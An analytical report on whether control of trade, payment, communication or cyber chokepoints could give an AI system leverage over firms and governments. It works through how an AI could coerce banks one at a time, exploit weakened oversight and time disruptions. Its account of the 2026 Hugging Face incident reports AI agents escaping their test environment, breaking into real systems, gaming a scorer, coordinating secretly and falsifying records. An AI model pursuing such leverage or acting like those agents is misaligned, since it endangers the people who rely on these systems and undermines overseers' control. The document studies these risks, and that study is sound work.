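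The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. If it closes, sellers in the Gulf can reach few other customers, so more than two-thirds of the trade that would need a new partner is lost. Goods used in production worth about 1 percent of world GDP pass through the strait each year. In the model, closing it removes production worth 2.83 percent of world GDP, almost three times the value of those goods.

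This model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between an industry's inputs. At that elasticity, halving a 2 percent input in the worked example reduced output by only 2 percent, so the large loss does not depend on extreme assumptions about how irreplaceable oil is within any one factory. Much of the loss comes from shortages and cancelled orders spreading between firms. The direct loss is 0.60 percent of world GDP, and the total after these effects spread is nearly five times as large. Brunei's trade through the strait is worth less than 1 percent of its GDP, but it loses 16 percent of its GDP, mainly because the Asian refineries and power companies that buy its oil and gas are short of Gulf supplies and cut back.

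Closing the Panama Canal causes the second-largest loss, 0.32 percent of world GDP, far behind Hormuz. Closing the Strait of Malacca costs 0.17 percent, although many of the world's long shipping routes use it, because ships can take other Indonesian straits with a small detour. The Kerch Strait is the only way out of the Sea of Azov, but it carries so little trade that closing it costs the world 0.01 percent or less. A passage needs both heavy traffic and the lack of a good detour to be a serious chokepoint for the world, and only Hormuz has both to a high degree.

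Controlling more passages doesn't always add leverage. Closing Hormuz, the Suez Canal and Bab-el-Mandeb (the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea) together would cost about 3 percent of world GDP, a tenth less than the sum of the three separate closures. Ships that use Suez also pass through Bab-el-Mandeb, so closing Bab-el-Mandeb adds almost nothing once Suez is closed. The same should be true of computer systems. An actor that could already stop a payment at the sender's bank would gain little from also being able to stop it at the clearing house, but it would gain a lot from controlling the other ways of paying.

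The 2.83 percent loss could be too high or too low. It could be too high because Veetil and Vemmarath leave out oil reserves and the savings that higher prices would encourage. Counting the pipelines that bypass the strait reduces the loss by up to half. The evidence doesn't show how much trade would fail to find new partners, so the 30 percent minimum is a judgement. The estimate could be too low because they leave out goods on their way to households and, where their equations have several solutions, report the one with the smallest loss. In the other solutions, groups of producers that depend on each other all stop together.

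Whether displaced trade can return across a blocked link matters more than any of these. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) uses a rule that allows some of it to return. With that rule, closing Hormuz costs only 1.01 percent of world GDP, about the value of the goods that pass through. Veetil and Vemmarath think the rule suits sanctions, where the two sides can agree on exemptions, but not a strait closed by a third party. Their reason is plausible, but it means the amplification for Hormuz depends heavily on nobody being able to negotiate passage.

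This makes the number hard to use as a measure of leverage, because the holder of a chokepoint has to bargain to gain anything from it, letting through those who comply and blocking the rest. The model of Hormuz measures disruption, but the bargain in Clayton and colleagues requires control over who gets through.

Relative to GDP, the economies that mainly sell through Hormuz also lose between four and five times as much as those that mainly buy through it. The United Arab Emirates loses 32 percent and Saudi Arabia 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for South Korea, 5.5 percent for Japan and 0.6 percent for the United States. Iran, which shut the strait at the end of February 2026, belongs to a group of economies that together lose 23 percent. A Gulf exporter that tried to coerce its customers by closing the strait would therefore be hurt more than nearly all of them if its own cargoes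 had to stop too.

### Does the larger economy usually have the power?

Bhattathiripad and Veetil define economic power as a country's ability to harm another more than itself by ending their trade. Using 2022 data on 80 economies with 50 industries each, they simulate cutting the trade between each of the 3,160 possible pairs of economies in turn. For each cut, they let other buyers and sellers rearrange their trade as far as possible, then calculate what each of the two countries has lost as a share of its total sales, including sales of goods that other firms use up.

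If trade between two countries ended, their losses would usually be very unequal. In the median pair, one country would lose 4.4 times as large a share of its activity as the other, and in nearly three pairs in ten the ratio is 10 or more. Only one pair in seven is close to balanced. Mexico would lose 10.9 percent of its activity if its trade with the United States ended, while the United States would lose 0.6 percent. The United States would lose a smaller share than any of its 79 partners, and China would lose a smaller share than any partner except the United States. These rankings are much more reliable than the estimated sizes of the losses. Under each of 13 combinations of assumptions, the country with the smaller loss was the same in at least 99 percent of pairs.

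The larger economy is the more powerful one in 94 percent of pairs. To see why, Bhattathiripad and Veetil split the ratio of the two losses into two parts:

Smaller country's loss ÷ larger country's loss = (larger economy's size ÷ smaller economy's size) × (smaller country's loss in dollars ÷ larger country's loss in dollars)

The losses on the left are shares of each country's own activity. In the median pair, one economy is about five times the size of the other, but their dollar losses differ by a factor of only about 1.3. The larger country usually wins because a similar dollar loss is a smaller share of its economy.

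This partly supports the output-share view. Small economies rarely have power over large ones merely because they trade with them, so if AI were like a country, a small share of output would normally put it in the weaker position. But the analysis cuts off all trade between two countries, including clothes, cars and consulting, most of which is replaceable. It does not test what happens when a small country withholds one critical input.

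The exceptions, 195 pairs in which the smaller economy is the more powerful one, are closer to the chokepoint view. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but most of what it buys from Australia is oil, gas, coal and ores, which its factories need. South Korea loses about $4.60 of economic activity for each dollar of these imports it can't replace, while Australia loses about $1.70 for each dollar of those lost sales. If their trade ended, South Korea would lose 1.2 percent of its economic activity and Australia 0.8 percent. Among pairs where neither economy is more than twice the size of the other, the smaller one is more powerful 23 percent of the time. So what a country sells can outweigh a modest difference in size, but seldom a large one.

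### What changes if the holder is an AI?

None of these economists had AI in mind, and a trading country differs from an AI system in ways that affect the answer.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil compare the exports, wages and taxes a country loses when it stops trading with the size of its economy. An AI system that stopped a payment network would cost its owner fees, but the system might have no use for the money. If its own losses were close to zero, it could have great leverage with a tiny share of output, and the advantage of size would disappear. But the system could also lose its electricity, its computers or its existence, which trade tables don't include. Today's AI systems would lose all of these, so counting only the fees would make them look far more powerful than they are.

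All three models also treat the holder's position as given. Nobody in Mexico can dismiss the government of the United States, and in the Hormuz model nobody tries to reopen the strait. But a bank can dismiss an AI system whose authority is only delegated. The estimates therefore indicate what control of a chokepoint might be worth to an AI system that already had it, not how likely the system is to get that control.

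Market-share statistics could understate how much an AI system controls. Suppose ten payment companies each have a tenth of the market. In the formula of Clayton and colleagues, none has much power, because customers can switch to the other nine. But if all ten relied on copies of one AI model that acted together, the share under common control would be 100 percent, while a regulator who looked only at market shares would see healthy competition. The ten companies could still switch their copies off if they had another way to run their systems.

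An AI system would also have difficulty making believable promises. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a firm gives in to keep its supplies, so it would have no reason to give in if it expected the hegemon to cut them off anyway. Countries can make their promises more believable through treaties, international organisations and a long record of past behaviour. An AI system that had just seized a payment network would have none of these, and the seizure would be a good reason to distrust it. It could still try to build trust by restoring service as soon as each demand was met.

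The most important limit on this leverage is that targets won't concede more than they would lose if the threat were carried out. Closing the Strait of Hormuz for a year would cost the world about as much output as the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic did, and governments would surely accept that loss rather than hand over the right to govern. If these estimates are roughly right, an economic chokepoint like this could win an AI system money, exemptions or a delay in some regulation, but not the power to govern.

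There are two ways around this limit. One is to threaten harm that hardly shows up in GDP. When a hospital loses power, the lost output is the value of the treatment it would have given, which may be far less than people would pay to keep the patients alive. The other is to ask for a little at a time. Each concession could be a smaller loss than a cutoff, even if all of them together are a far larger one. A government that saw where this was heading would refuse early, while it still had alternatives, but refusing would mean accepting a definite loss now to avoid an uncertain one later.

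## What would control of payments or communications give an AI?

Payment and communication networks already run mostly on software, so an AI system could come to operate one long before it could run a farm or a port. But it would most likely only operate the network, without owning it or having the legal right to decide who may use it. Governments and owners have used networks to coerce others many times, but people who only operated them have been much better at causing disruption than at winning concessions.

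### How does money cross a border?

A cross-border payment is a series of messages and changes to accounts. A research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of a Belarusian fertiliser producer that sells to a customer in Azerbaijan and wants dollars. Each company's bank keeps dollars in an account at a large American bank, its *correspondent*. The payment then takes four steps:

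1. The customer tells its bank in Azerbaijan to pay. The bank sends an instruction to its correspondent, JPMorgan Chase, usually over SWIFT, the network that carries most international payment messages.
2. JPMorgan checks the payment and deducts the money from the Azerbaijani bank's account. It now owes that sum to Citibank, the Belarusian bank's correspondent. Working out who owes what is *clearing*.
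3. JPMorgan pays Citibank by moving money between their accounts at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. This is *settlement*, and it ends the debt between them.
4. Citibank credits the Belarusian bank, which credits the producer.

Any of these banks can stop the payment by refusing to change an account. SWIFT can refuse to carry the message, and a government can order any bank or network under its jurisdiction to refuse. These powers are very unequal. In 2020 SWIFT connected more than 11,000 institutions and carried 37.7 million messages a day, but Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023) stress in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* that it holds no funds and settles no payments. A bank cut off from SWIFT still has its money and can send instructions by slower means, but if it loses its last dollar correspondent, it has no dollar account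 for anyone to pay into.

An AI system that could only block SWIFT messages could delay payments but not take the money. To take money, it would have to send messages that looked genuine and got past other people's checks. In 2016, thieves who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 fake SWIFT instructions to move almost $1 billion. The New York bank carried out five, worth $101 million, and held back the rest.

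### What can the holder of a hub see and stop?

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, describe two ways states use a hub that nearly everyone in a network depends on, such as SWIFT. The *panopticon effect* is the ability to learn about others from what passes through the hub. The *chokepoint effect* is the ability to limit or punish others' use of it. For either, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it act.

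SWIFT's history shows how much access to payment records depends on the law. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury sent subpoenas, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. At first, as Cipriani and colleagues recount, the Treasury received every message sent within certain periods. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT later reorganised its data centres so that messages between countries in its European zone, which most countries chose to join, stayed out of reach of US surveillance.

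An AI system might get the panopticon effect more easily than a state does. If a bank uses AI to screen payments for fraud, the AI has to read them, so it needs no court order. An AI that did this at many banks could learn which companies were about to run out of cash or which ministry was buying weapons. This would help it choose targets and time its threats, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas a customer whose payment is blocked complains within hours. But information alone doesn't force anyone to do anything. The system would also need a way to combine what it learned at different banks, which normally keep their data separate.

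Denying access is more visible, and SWIFT has been reluctant to do it without a legal order. From 2004 human rights groups asked it to disconnect banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, but it declined because no European Union (EU) law required it to. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, after a US Senate committee had backed sanctions on SWIFT and the EU had made it illegal to serve them. Farrell and Newman doubt that the US or the EU could easily have done this alone, since SWIFT is based in Belgium and the EU would probably not have acted without American pressure.

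SWIFT shut Iran's central bank and other major banks out of the main channel for international payments. Iran's negotiators made ending this exclusion a priority in the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement, so it probably helped to win a concession. But Iran was also under many other sanctions, including an EU oil embargo, and it agreed only to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief. When the United States left the agreement in 2018 and SWIFT cut off key Iranian banks again, Iran did not accept tougher terms, and the following year it began to exceed the agreement's limits.

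### What did cutting off Russian banks achieve?

Russia was a much larger target. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks from 12 March, three more from 14 June, including Sberbank, the largest, and others later. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which has an interest in the matter, counts 93 Russian institutions cut off since the invasion and none readmitted, according to UNN's *No Russian bank has been able to regain access to SWIFT*. The service also says that Russian users sent 70 million SWIFT messages in 2022, 55.5 percent fewer than in 2021, and 18 million in 2024. Those figures imply a drop of nearly 90 percent from 2021 to 2024.

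The exclusions considerably reduced Russian trade. In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei use records of individual Russian transactions to estimate that the first round reduced imports from the EU and the United States by 24.2 percent and exports to them by 18.9 percent, not counting the effect of trade sanctions. The second round reduced imports by a further 36.7 percent and exports by a further 17.3 percent. Much of the decline came from firms that stopped trading abroad altogether.

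The largest effect found came from Western banks leaving Russia, which reduced imports from Western countries by 48.8 percent. Governments generally had not ordered these banks to leave, so the power in this case came from private ownership rather than the law. The banks left because of business risk, pressure from shareholders and customers, or their executives' moral judgement.

The damage also spread beyond the official targets. According to the Becker Friedman Institute brief, the share of sanctioned banks with a dollar correspondent fell from 87 percent before the United States sanctioned them to 28 percent afterwards. Unsanctioned banks in Russia, Belarus, Myanmar and Kyrgyzstan lost connections too, probably because foreign banks worried about being punished for dealing with them or about who would be next. A threat that makes third parties nervous can therefore have effects beyond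 what the threatener directly controls. But the foreign banks were nervous because they believed that the US Treasury could fine them, and they would have less reason to fear an AI system that everyone was trying to switch off.

Still, the exclusions did not stop the war. Asia Times argues that they failed to deliver the quick financial shock their designers intended, because Russia kept exporting and its oil revenue rose, although this hid real damage. Russian firms also switched currencies. In 2022, the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports rose from under 1 percent to 16 percent and the rouble's from 12 to 34 percent, according to central bank figures cited by Re: Russia. Russia had also built its own messaging system, SPFS, after earlier sanctions in 2014. Clayton and colleagues consider SPFS and a similar Chinese system inefficient substitutes so far, but an inefficient substitute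 can be enough to keep an economy going.

The coalition also left gaps, some on purpose. It let Gazprombank keep handling energy payments because European countries were still buying Russian gas. The Kyiv Independent's *Painful for Russia* reports that the American licence for this was not due to end until March 2025, three years into the war. In August 2025, Free Russia Foundation's *The Evolution of Sanctions* reported that 200 smaller Russian banks were still on SWIFT.

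This case weakens the idea that control of payments would let an AI system dictate to a large country. The coalition had legal authority, most of the world's major correspondent banks and years to tighten its measures, but it made Russia poorer without changing its main policy. An AI system that controlled a country's *domestic* payments could do faster damage, since people would immediately be unable to buy food with their cards. The sanctions didn't test this, because Russia's central bank had set up a domestic network that kept processing card payments in shops after Visa and Mastercard left.

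### What can an operator do without legal authority?

The cyberattack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 is a better test of technical access alone. Change, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, passed bills and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Few Americans had heard of it, but by a common estimate it handled about half of US medical claims. On 21 February, criminals encrypted its systems and demanded a ransom. UnitedHealth cut the connections to Change's data centres the same day to stop the infection from spreading. Pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance, and doctors stopped getting paid.

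In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 94 percent of hospitals reported financial damage and 74 percent reported effects on patient care. UnitedHealth restored most pharmacy services within about two weeks and began to restore medical claims after about four, but the full claims service did not return until November. In the meantime, it lent doctors and hospitals about $9 billion. The attack cost UnitedHealth about $3.1 billion in 2024.

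The Change Healthcare attackers got $22 million, which is 0.7 percent of UnitedHealth's costs and an even smaller share of the total harm. They could stop the system but not run it, and they could not credibly promise to behave well once paid. A second group soon threatened to publish the same stolen data. The attack is strong evidence that a company with a small share of output can be a chokepoint, but much weaker evidence that an intruder can turn a chokepoint into power. An AI system with more patience and a better plan, however, might have asked for something other than money.

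That July, the security company CrowdStrike, whose customers had willingly given it deep access to their computers, accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Microsoft put that at less than 1 percent of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines had to be repaired by hand, and it took ten days to get 99 percent of the crashed machines working again. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, compared with CrowdStrike's sales of about $3.1 billion in its previous financial year.

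An AI system with permission to send such updates could cause the same damage deliberately. But it couldn't control the computers it had crashed, and customers could remove the software once they stopped trusting the supplier. The system would gain more power from a working network that it could switch off for selected users.

### Who decided where Starlink worked?

Starlink comes closer to that kind of control. The satellite internet network, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, became essential to Ukraine's army in 2022 after Russia damaged other links. That September Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had also told a SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas that included parts of Kherson province, where Ukrainian troops were advancing.

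According to Reuters, staff disabled at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian drones lost their connections, artillery units had trouble aiming, and an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine took the town anyway about six weeks later.

In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry began to let only registered Starlink terminals connect in Ukraine, which cut off many that Russian units had obtained through third parties. Agence France-Presse calculated from maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Ukraine then retook about 200 square kilometres in five days. The institute thought Russia's loss of Starlink had probably helped, but the effect is hard to separate from everything else happening at the front.

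Musk's power came from ownership. He held no public office in 2022, and the engineer who reportedly carried out his order could cut coverage but had no right to decide whether to. An AI system that managed Starlink would be in the engineer's position. It could switch off a region, and SpaceX's staff would try to switch it back on. In July 2025 a fault in Starlink's software took the whole network down for about two and a half hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported that the link had failed along the entire front.

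Control of communications, unlike control of payments, could decide a battle in two and a half hours, though that is too short a time to extract much from a government. An AI system that wanted a particular event to go one way might not need to bargain, just as coup plotters don't bargain over the radio station. It would only need to choose the right moment and accept that people would probably remove it afterwards.

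### Will people hand over these systems anyway?

The argument so far assumes that people would want to remove an AI operator that misbehaved, and that they could. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes both assumptions. It argues that AI won't have to seize critical systems because people will hand them over willingly. MIRI campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, though authors in this essay series speak only for themselves.

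According to the essay, firms connect the best AI they can get to whatever it improves, so any system strong enough to threaten humanity will probably already be running much of the economy's infrastructure. In the essay's view, which Kulveit and colleagues share, competition will hurt firms that insist on oversight. In its example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs, but one firm studies each recommendation before acting on it. If the AIs are better than human traders, the firm that simply follows the advice makes many more trades and much more money.

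The second half of the argument is that people won't take the systems back. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered a two-minute national power cut in his honour but dropped the idea after protests about the cost and danger. An AI shutdown would have to last much longer, and people would disagree about whether there was any threat. People also come to treat each improvement as the minimum they expect. If a hospital used to save 100 patients a week and now saves 200 with AI, removing the AI looks like killing 100 people a week.

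The trading example suits the essay's argument because speed matters so much in trading. A clearing house earns little by making more decisions than its rivals, and one large mistake could ruin it. Its managers therefore have a stronger reason to keep checks, as do banks, which remain liable for payments that their software gets wrong. AI also makes it cheaper for firms to change suppliers, as the essay notes, which weakens its claim about lock-in, at least while several companies sell models of similar quality. A bank that distrusts one model can replace it without giving up AI, though this would help little if the replacement had the same hidden aims.

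UnitedHealth's response is a counterexample to the idea that people can't bring themselves to switch off something essential. Within hours, it disconnected a system that handled about half of the country's medical claims, knowing that this would stop payments to hospitals. However, the company owned the system, knew it was under attack and didn't have to persuade anyone else. The essay is more convincing about slow and disputed dangers that many countries would have to act on together.

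### How much authority do AI agents have in finance and telecoms?

Banks and networks are giving AI more authority, as MIRI predicts, but by early 2026 that authority was still mostly narrow. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, 75 percent were using AI. About 55 percent of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous.

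By mid-2025 the American bank BNY had dozens of what it calls digital employees, AI agents with their own logins and human managers. Some checked payment instructions, a step at which someone can stop a payment. BNY assigned each copy of an agent to a single team so that none had wide access to the bank's information.

Payment networks have started to let AI agents spend customers' money. Visa said in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases started by agents. By comparison, it processed more than 250 billion transactions in its previous financial year. In March 2026 Santander and Mastercard announced what they called Europe's first live payment carried out from start to finish by an AI agent, within limits fixed in advance. The agents in these schemes can use the network to make purchases, but they don't control who else can use a card.

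Telecoms companies may be ahead of banks in letting AI operate their systems. The industry grades its networks from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself. China Mobile aimed to reach level 4 by 2025, and Deutsche Telekom announced an agent in 2025 meant to find and fix faults in its mobile network. An agent that can reroute traffic to fix a fault might also be able to cut off a district. The danger depends on details that companies seldom publish, such as which commands the agent can give without approval.

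The usual reply to MIRI's argument is that delegated authority is limited, logged and revocable. An agent can spend only up to a set amount, the bank keeps a record, and a manager can cancel the agent's login. This is true of the payment schemes, so the number of AI agents in banks is a poor measure of how much power AI has.

Each safeguard can weaken as people delegate more to AI agents. A spending limit restricts one agent, but ten thousand agents that run on the same model could each stay within their limits and together use up a bank's cash. Logs help only if someone reads them in time, and a bank that processes millions of payments a day will probably use AI to read its logs. The right to revoke an agent's access is most useful while the bank has another way to make payments. If the bank has dismissed the staff who used to check payments, its manager still has the legal authority to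 cancel the agent's login, but can't easily use it because the bank would then be unable to pay anyone.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have exit plans for the technology suppliers that their critical functions depend on. These plans might not work in practice. It would be more useful to know how long a bank can run without its AI, but few banks publish that figure.

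### Are banks easier to coerce than governments?

An AI system that controlled a payment network could choose whom to threaten. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that a dominant country may do better by threatening private firms than by threatening their government, because each firm considers its own costs but not how its decision affects other firms.

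An AI system that runs a country's main payment network could get banks to give up a rival network even when they would all be better off keeping it. Suppose the banks use both networks, and the AI system threatens to cut off any bank that doesn't drop the smaller rival. The main network is worth 6 to each bank. The rival is worth 10 to each bank while they all use it, but only 4 to a bank that stays after the others have left. A bank that expects the others to obey will obey too, because 6 is more than the 4 it would get by staying with the rival. A government deciding for all the banks together would refuse, because each bank would then get 10 from the rival instead of 6 from the main network.

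By threatening the banks separately, the AI system could remove the alternative that limits its power, and its leverage would then grow faster than its market share. But this depends on what each bank expects the others to do. A bank that expected the others to hold out would compare 6 with 10 and refuse as well. A regulator could encourage banks to refuse by forbidding them to comply, or by promising to support those that refused. The model rules out such intervention because it assumes that the government does nothing while a foreign power coerces its firms.

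The Change Healthcare attack fits the general pattern, since UnitedHealth paid the ransom even though American authorities advise companies not to. Firms can concede only what they have, though. A bank can give an AI system money, computing power or a longer contract, but it can't repeal a law on AI or order the army to stand down.

To do that, the system would have to threaten a government. In the same model, one advantage of this is that a threat against one industry can make the government change another, so the threatener can combine all the harm it is able to do. An AI system that controlled payments could in principle demand weaker rules for AI companies in return for keeping the shops open. But the government would see the harm to the whole country, and it could make laws against the system's owners and suppliers and send police to the data centre.

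## What does cyber access give, and how much have AI agents had?

Hacking takes skill and computing power, but an AI system can do it without an employer, customers, a licence or staff. It therefore probably depends less on share of economic output than any other route to a chokepoint. *Access* means being inside a system, and *disruption* means being able to stop it working. Neither amounts to *control*, because the owners can still remove the intruder.

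### Why is control so much harder than access?

Someone who steals the password of one employee at a water company can read that employee's email. To stop the water, the intruder also has to reach the computers that run the pumps, which many companies keep on a separate network, and work out which commands shut the pumps off. Control would take far more, because the intruder would have to keep water flowing to customers who obeyed and cut it off from those who refused, perhaps for months, while engineers changed the passwords, unplugged the network and turned valves by hand.

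Access is also easier to get than control, because an intruder needs only one successful break-in to gain access, but has to block all of a company's ways back into its own system at once to keep control. Suppose an intruder has a 1 percent chance of getting into any one company. If it tries 500 companies, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 percent. Now suppose a company has 20 ways back into its system, and the intruder has a 90 percent chance of blocking each. The chance of blocking all 20 is 0.9^20, or 12 percent. These figures are invented, and in practice the chances aren't independent, since one administrator's account may open or close many routes. Still, AI's ability to make thousands of attempts with little effort should help it much more with getting in than with staying in charge.

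Disruption lies somewhere in between. Criminals shut down Change Healthcare without being able to run its payments, and CrowdStrike caused disruption by accident.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that US agencies tie to the Chinese state. By February 2024 the agencies had confirmed that it had broken into communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater organisations in the United States and its territories (TSA, 2024). In some networks the group had kept its access for at least five years. The cybersecurity agency CISA and its American partners believe it was positioning itself to disrupt or destroy infrastructure in a major crisis or war between the two countries (CISA, 2024). China denies involvement, and the group isn't known to have cut off anyone's water or power.

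Access can be valuable even if the intruder never disrupts anything. In August 2025, CISA and agencies from several countries reported that other Chinese state-sponsored groups had kept long-term access to networks around the world for espionage (CISA, 2025).

But an intruder can't use access as leverage while keeping it hidden, and once the intruder reveals it, the defenders know to look for it. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a closed meeting in Geneva the previous December, had made remarks that American officials took as an indirect admission of the intrusions and a warning over Taiwan. Neither government has announced any concession. China could also back any such warning with an army and the world's second-largest economy, which an AI system with the same access would lack. As with Starlink, the AI system might do better to use its access once,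 at the right moment, than to bargain with it.

### How good are AI systems at breaking in?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on hacking puzzles that require exploiting a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, solved 73 percent of them. AISI points out that each puzzle tests only one skill, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines.

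It therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which takes no special skill, improved results by up to 59 percent.

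Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The website tokenfeed reports that a later version finished six of ten and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck on the office network before it reached any industrial equipment. The industrial result matters more for the chokepoint view because it concerns the step from access to disruption.

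Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later version was better at the corporate attack. But small gains in reliability can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3 percent success rate on each step to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4 percent to finish six.

These simulations make the attacker's job easier. AISI gave the model explicit instructions and access to the network. The simulated company had no active defenders, so nobody investigated odd behaviour, changed passwords or disconnected machines. A clumsy attack that would have set off alarms in a real company had no consequences for the model. The attack also ended at the moment of takeover, so the simulations don't show whether the model could have kept control of the network for another week, which matters more for leverage.

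OpenAI has tested its own models against better-protected software. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, a level it had never given a model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
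- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when it knows only the general goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and, separately, went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

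OpenAI rated its own product, but the rating also obliged the company to add safeguards and restrict access, so it wasn't simply advertising. "Critical" describes how well Astra can break into systems. It doesn't mean Astra could run a power grid or a clearing house against the owners' will.

### What happened at Hugging Face?

AI agents have also broken into real systems. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in what it thought was an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off. In the test, called ExploitGym, models have to find and exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. Agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging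 Face from 11 to 13 July.

According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They went from a single process to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

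The agents seem to have done little with their access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

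*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do. It concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Two of the three researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the answers. In both explanations, the agents were trying to get a better score. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate described an agent that "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

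The agents' cooperation may be more important than the break-in. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share messages and files, and exchanged more than 70,000 in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly from what Wijk and colleagues call a general inclination to help their "peers". If copies of one model ran ten payment companies, they might therefore start to act together without being told to. They might not coordinate well, since the agents at Hugging Face also duplicated work and got into conflicts.

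Many agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of some 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. False entries would still be a problem for a bank that relied on the same kind of record.

These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their account of motives relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not fully explain why a model acts.

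### Who noticed, and how did it end?

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged it. The company cut the agents off on 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

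On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged agents that were breaking into the company's own research systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and made the connection on 20 July, 12 days after the first agents had reached the internet.

There had been earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity. Staff traced it to the same kind of test, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service that supplied software to OpenAI's research systems. They kept them for about nine days, until their heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. The next day OpenAI found the break-in and took the service offline. It made some repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

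This part of the story fits the chokepoint view better than the attack on Hugging Face does, because the service was a small chokepoint inside OpenAI and the agents went from having access to it to being close to controlling it. They then accidentally disrupted it, which got them noticed, and people shut it down within a day.

The attack on Hugging Face had mostly subsided before Hugging Face cut it off. Early on 12 July, a large number of agents stopped running at the same time, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why. Some of the agents' access remained. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by 25 July OpenAI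 had stopped all use of the research model.

### Other incidents in tests and training

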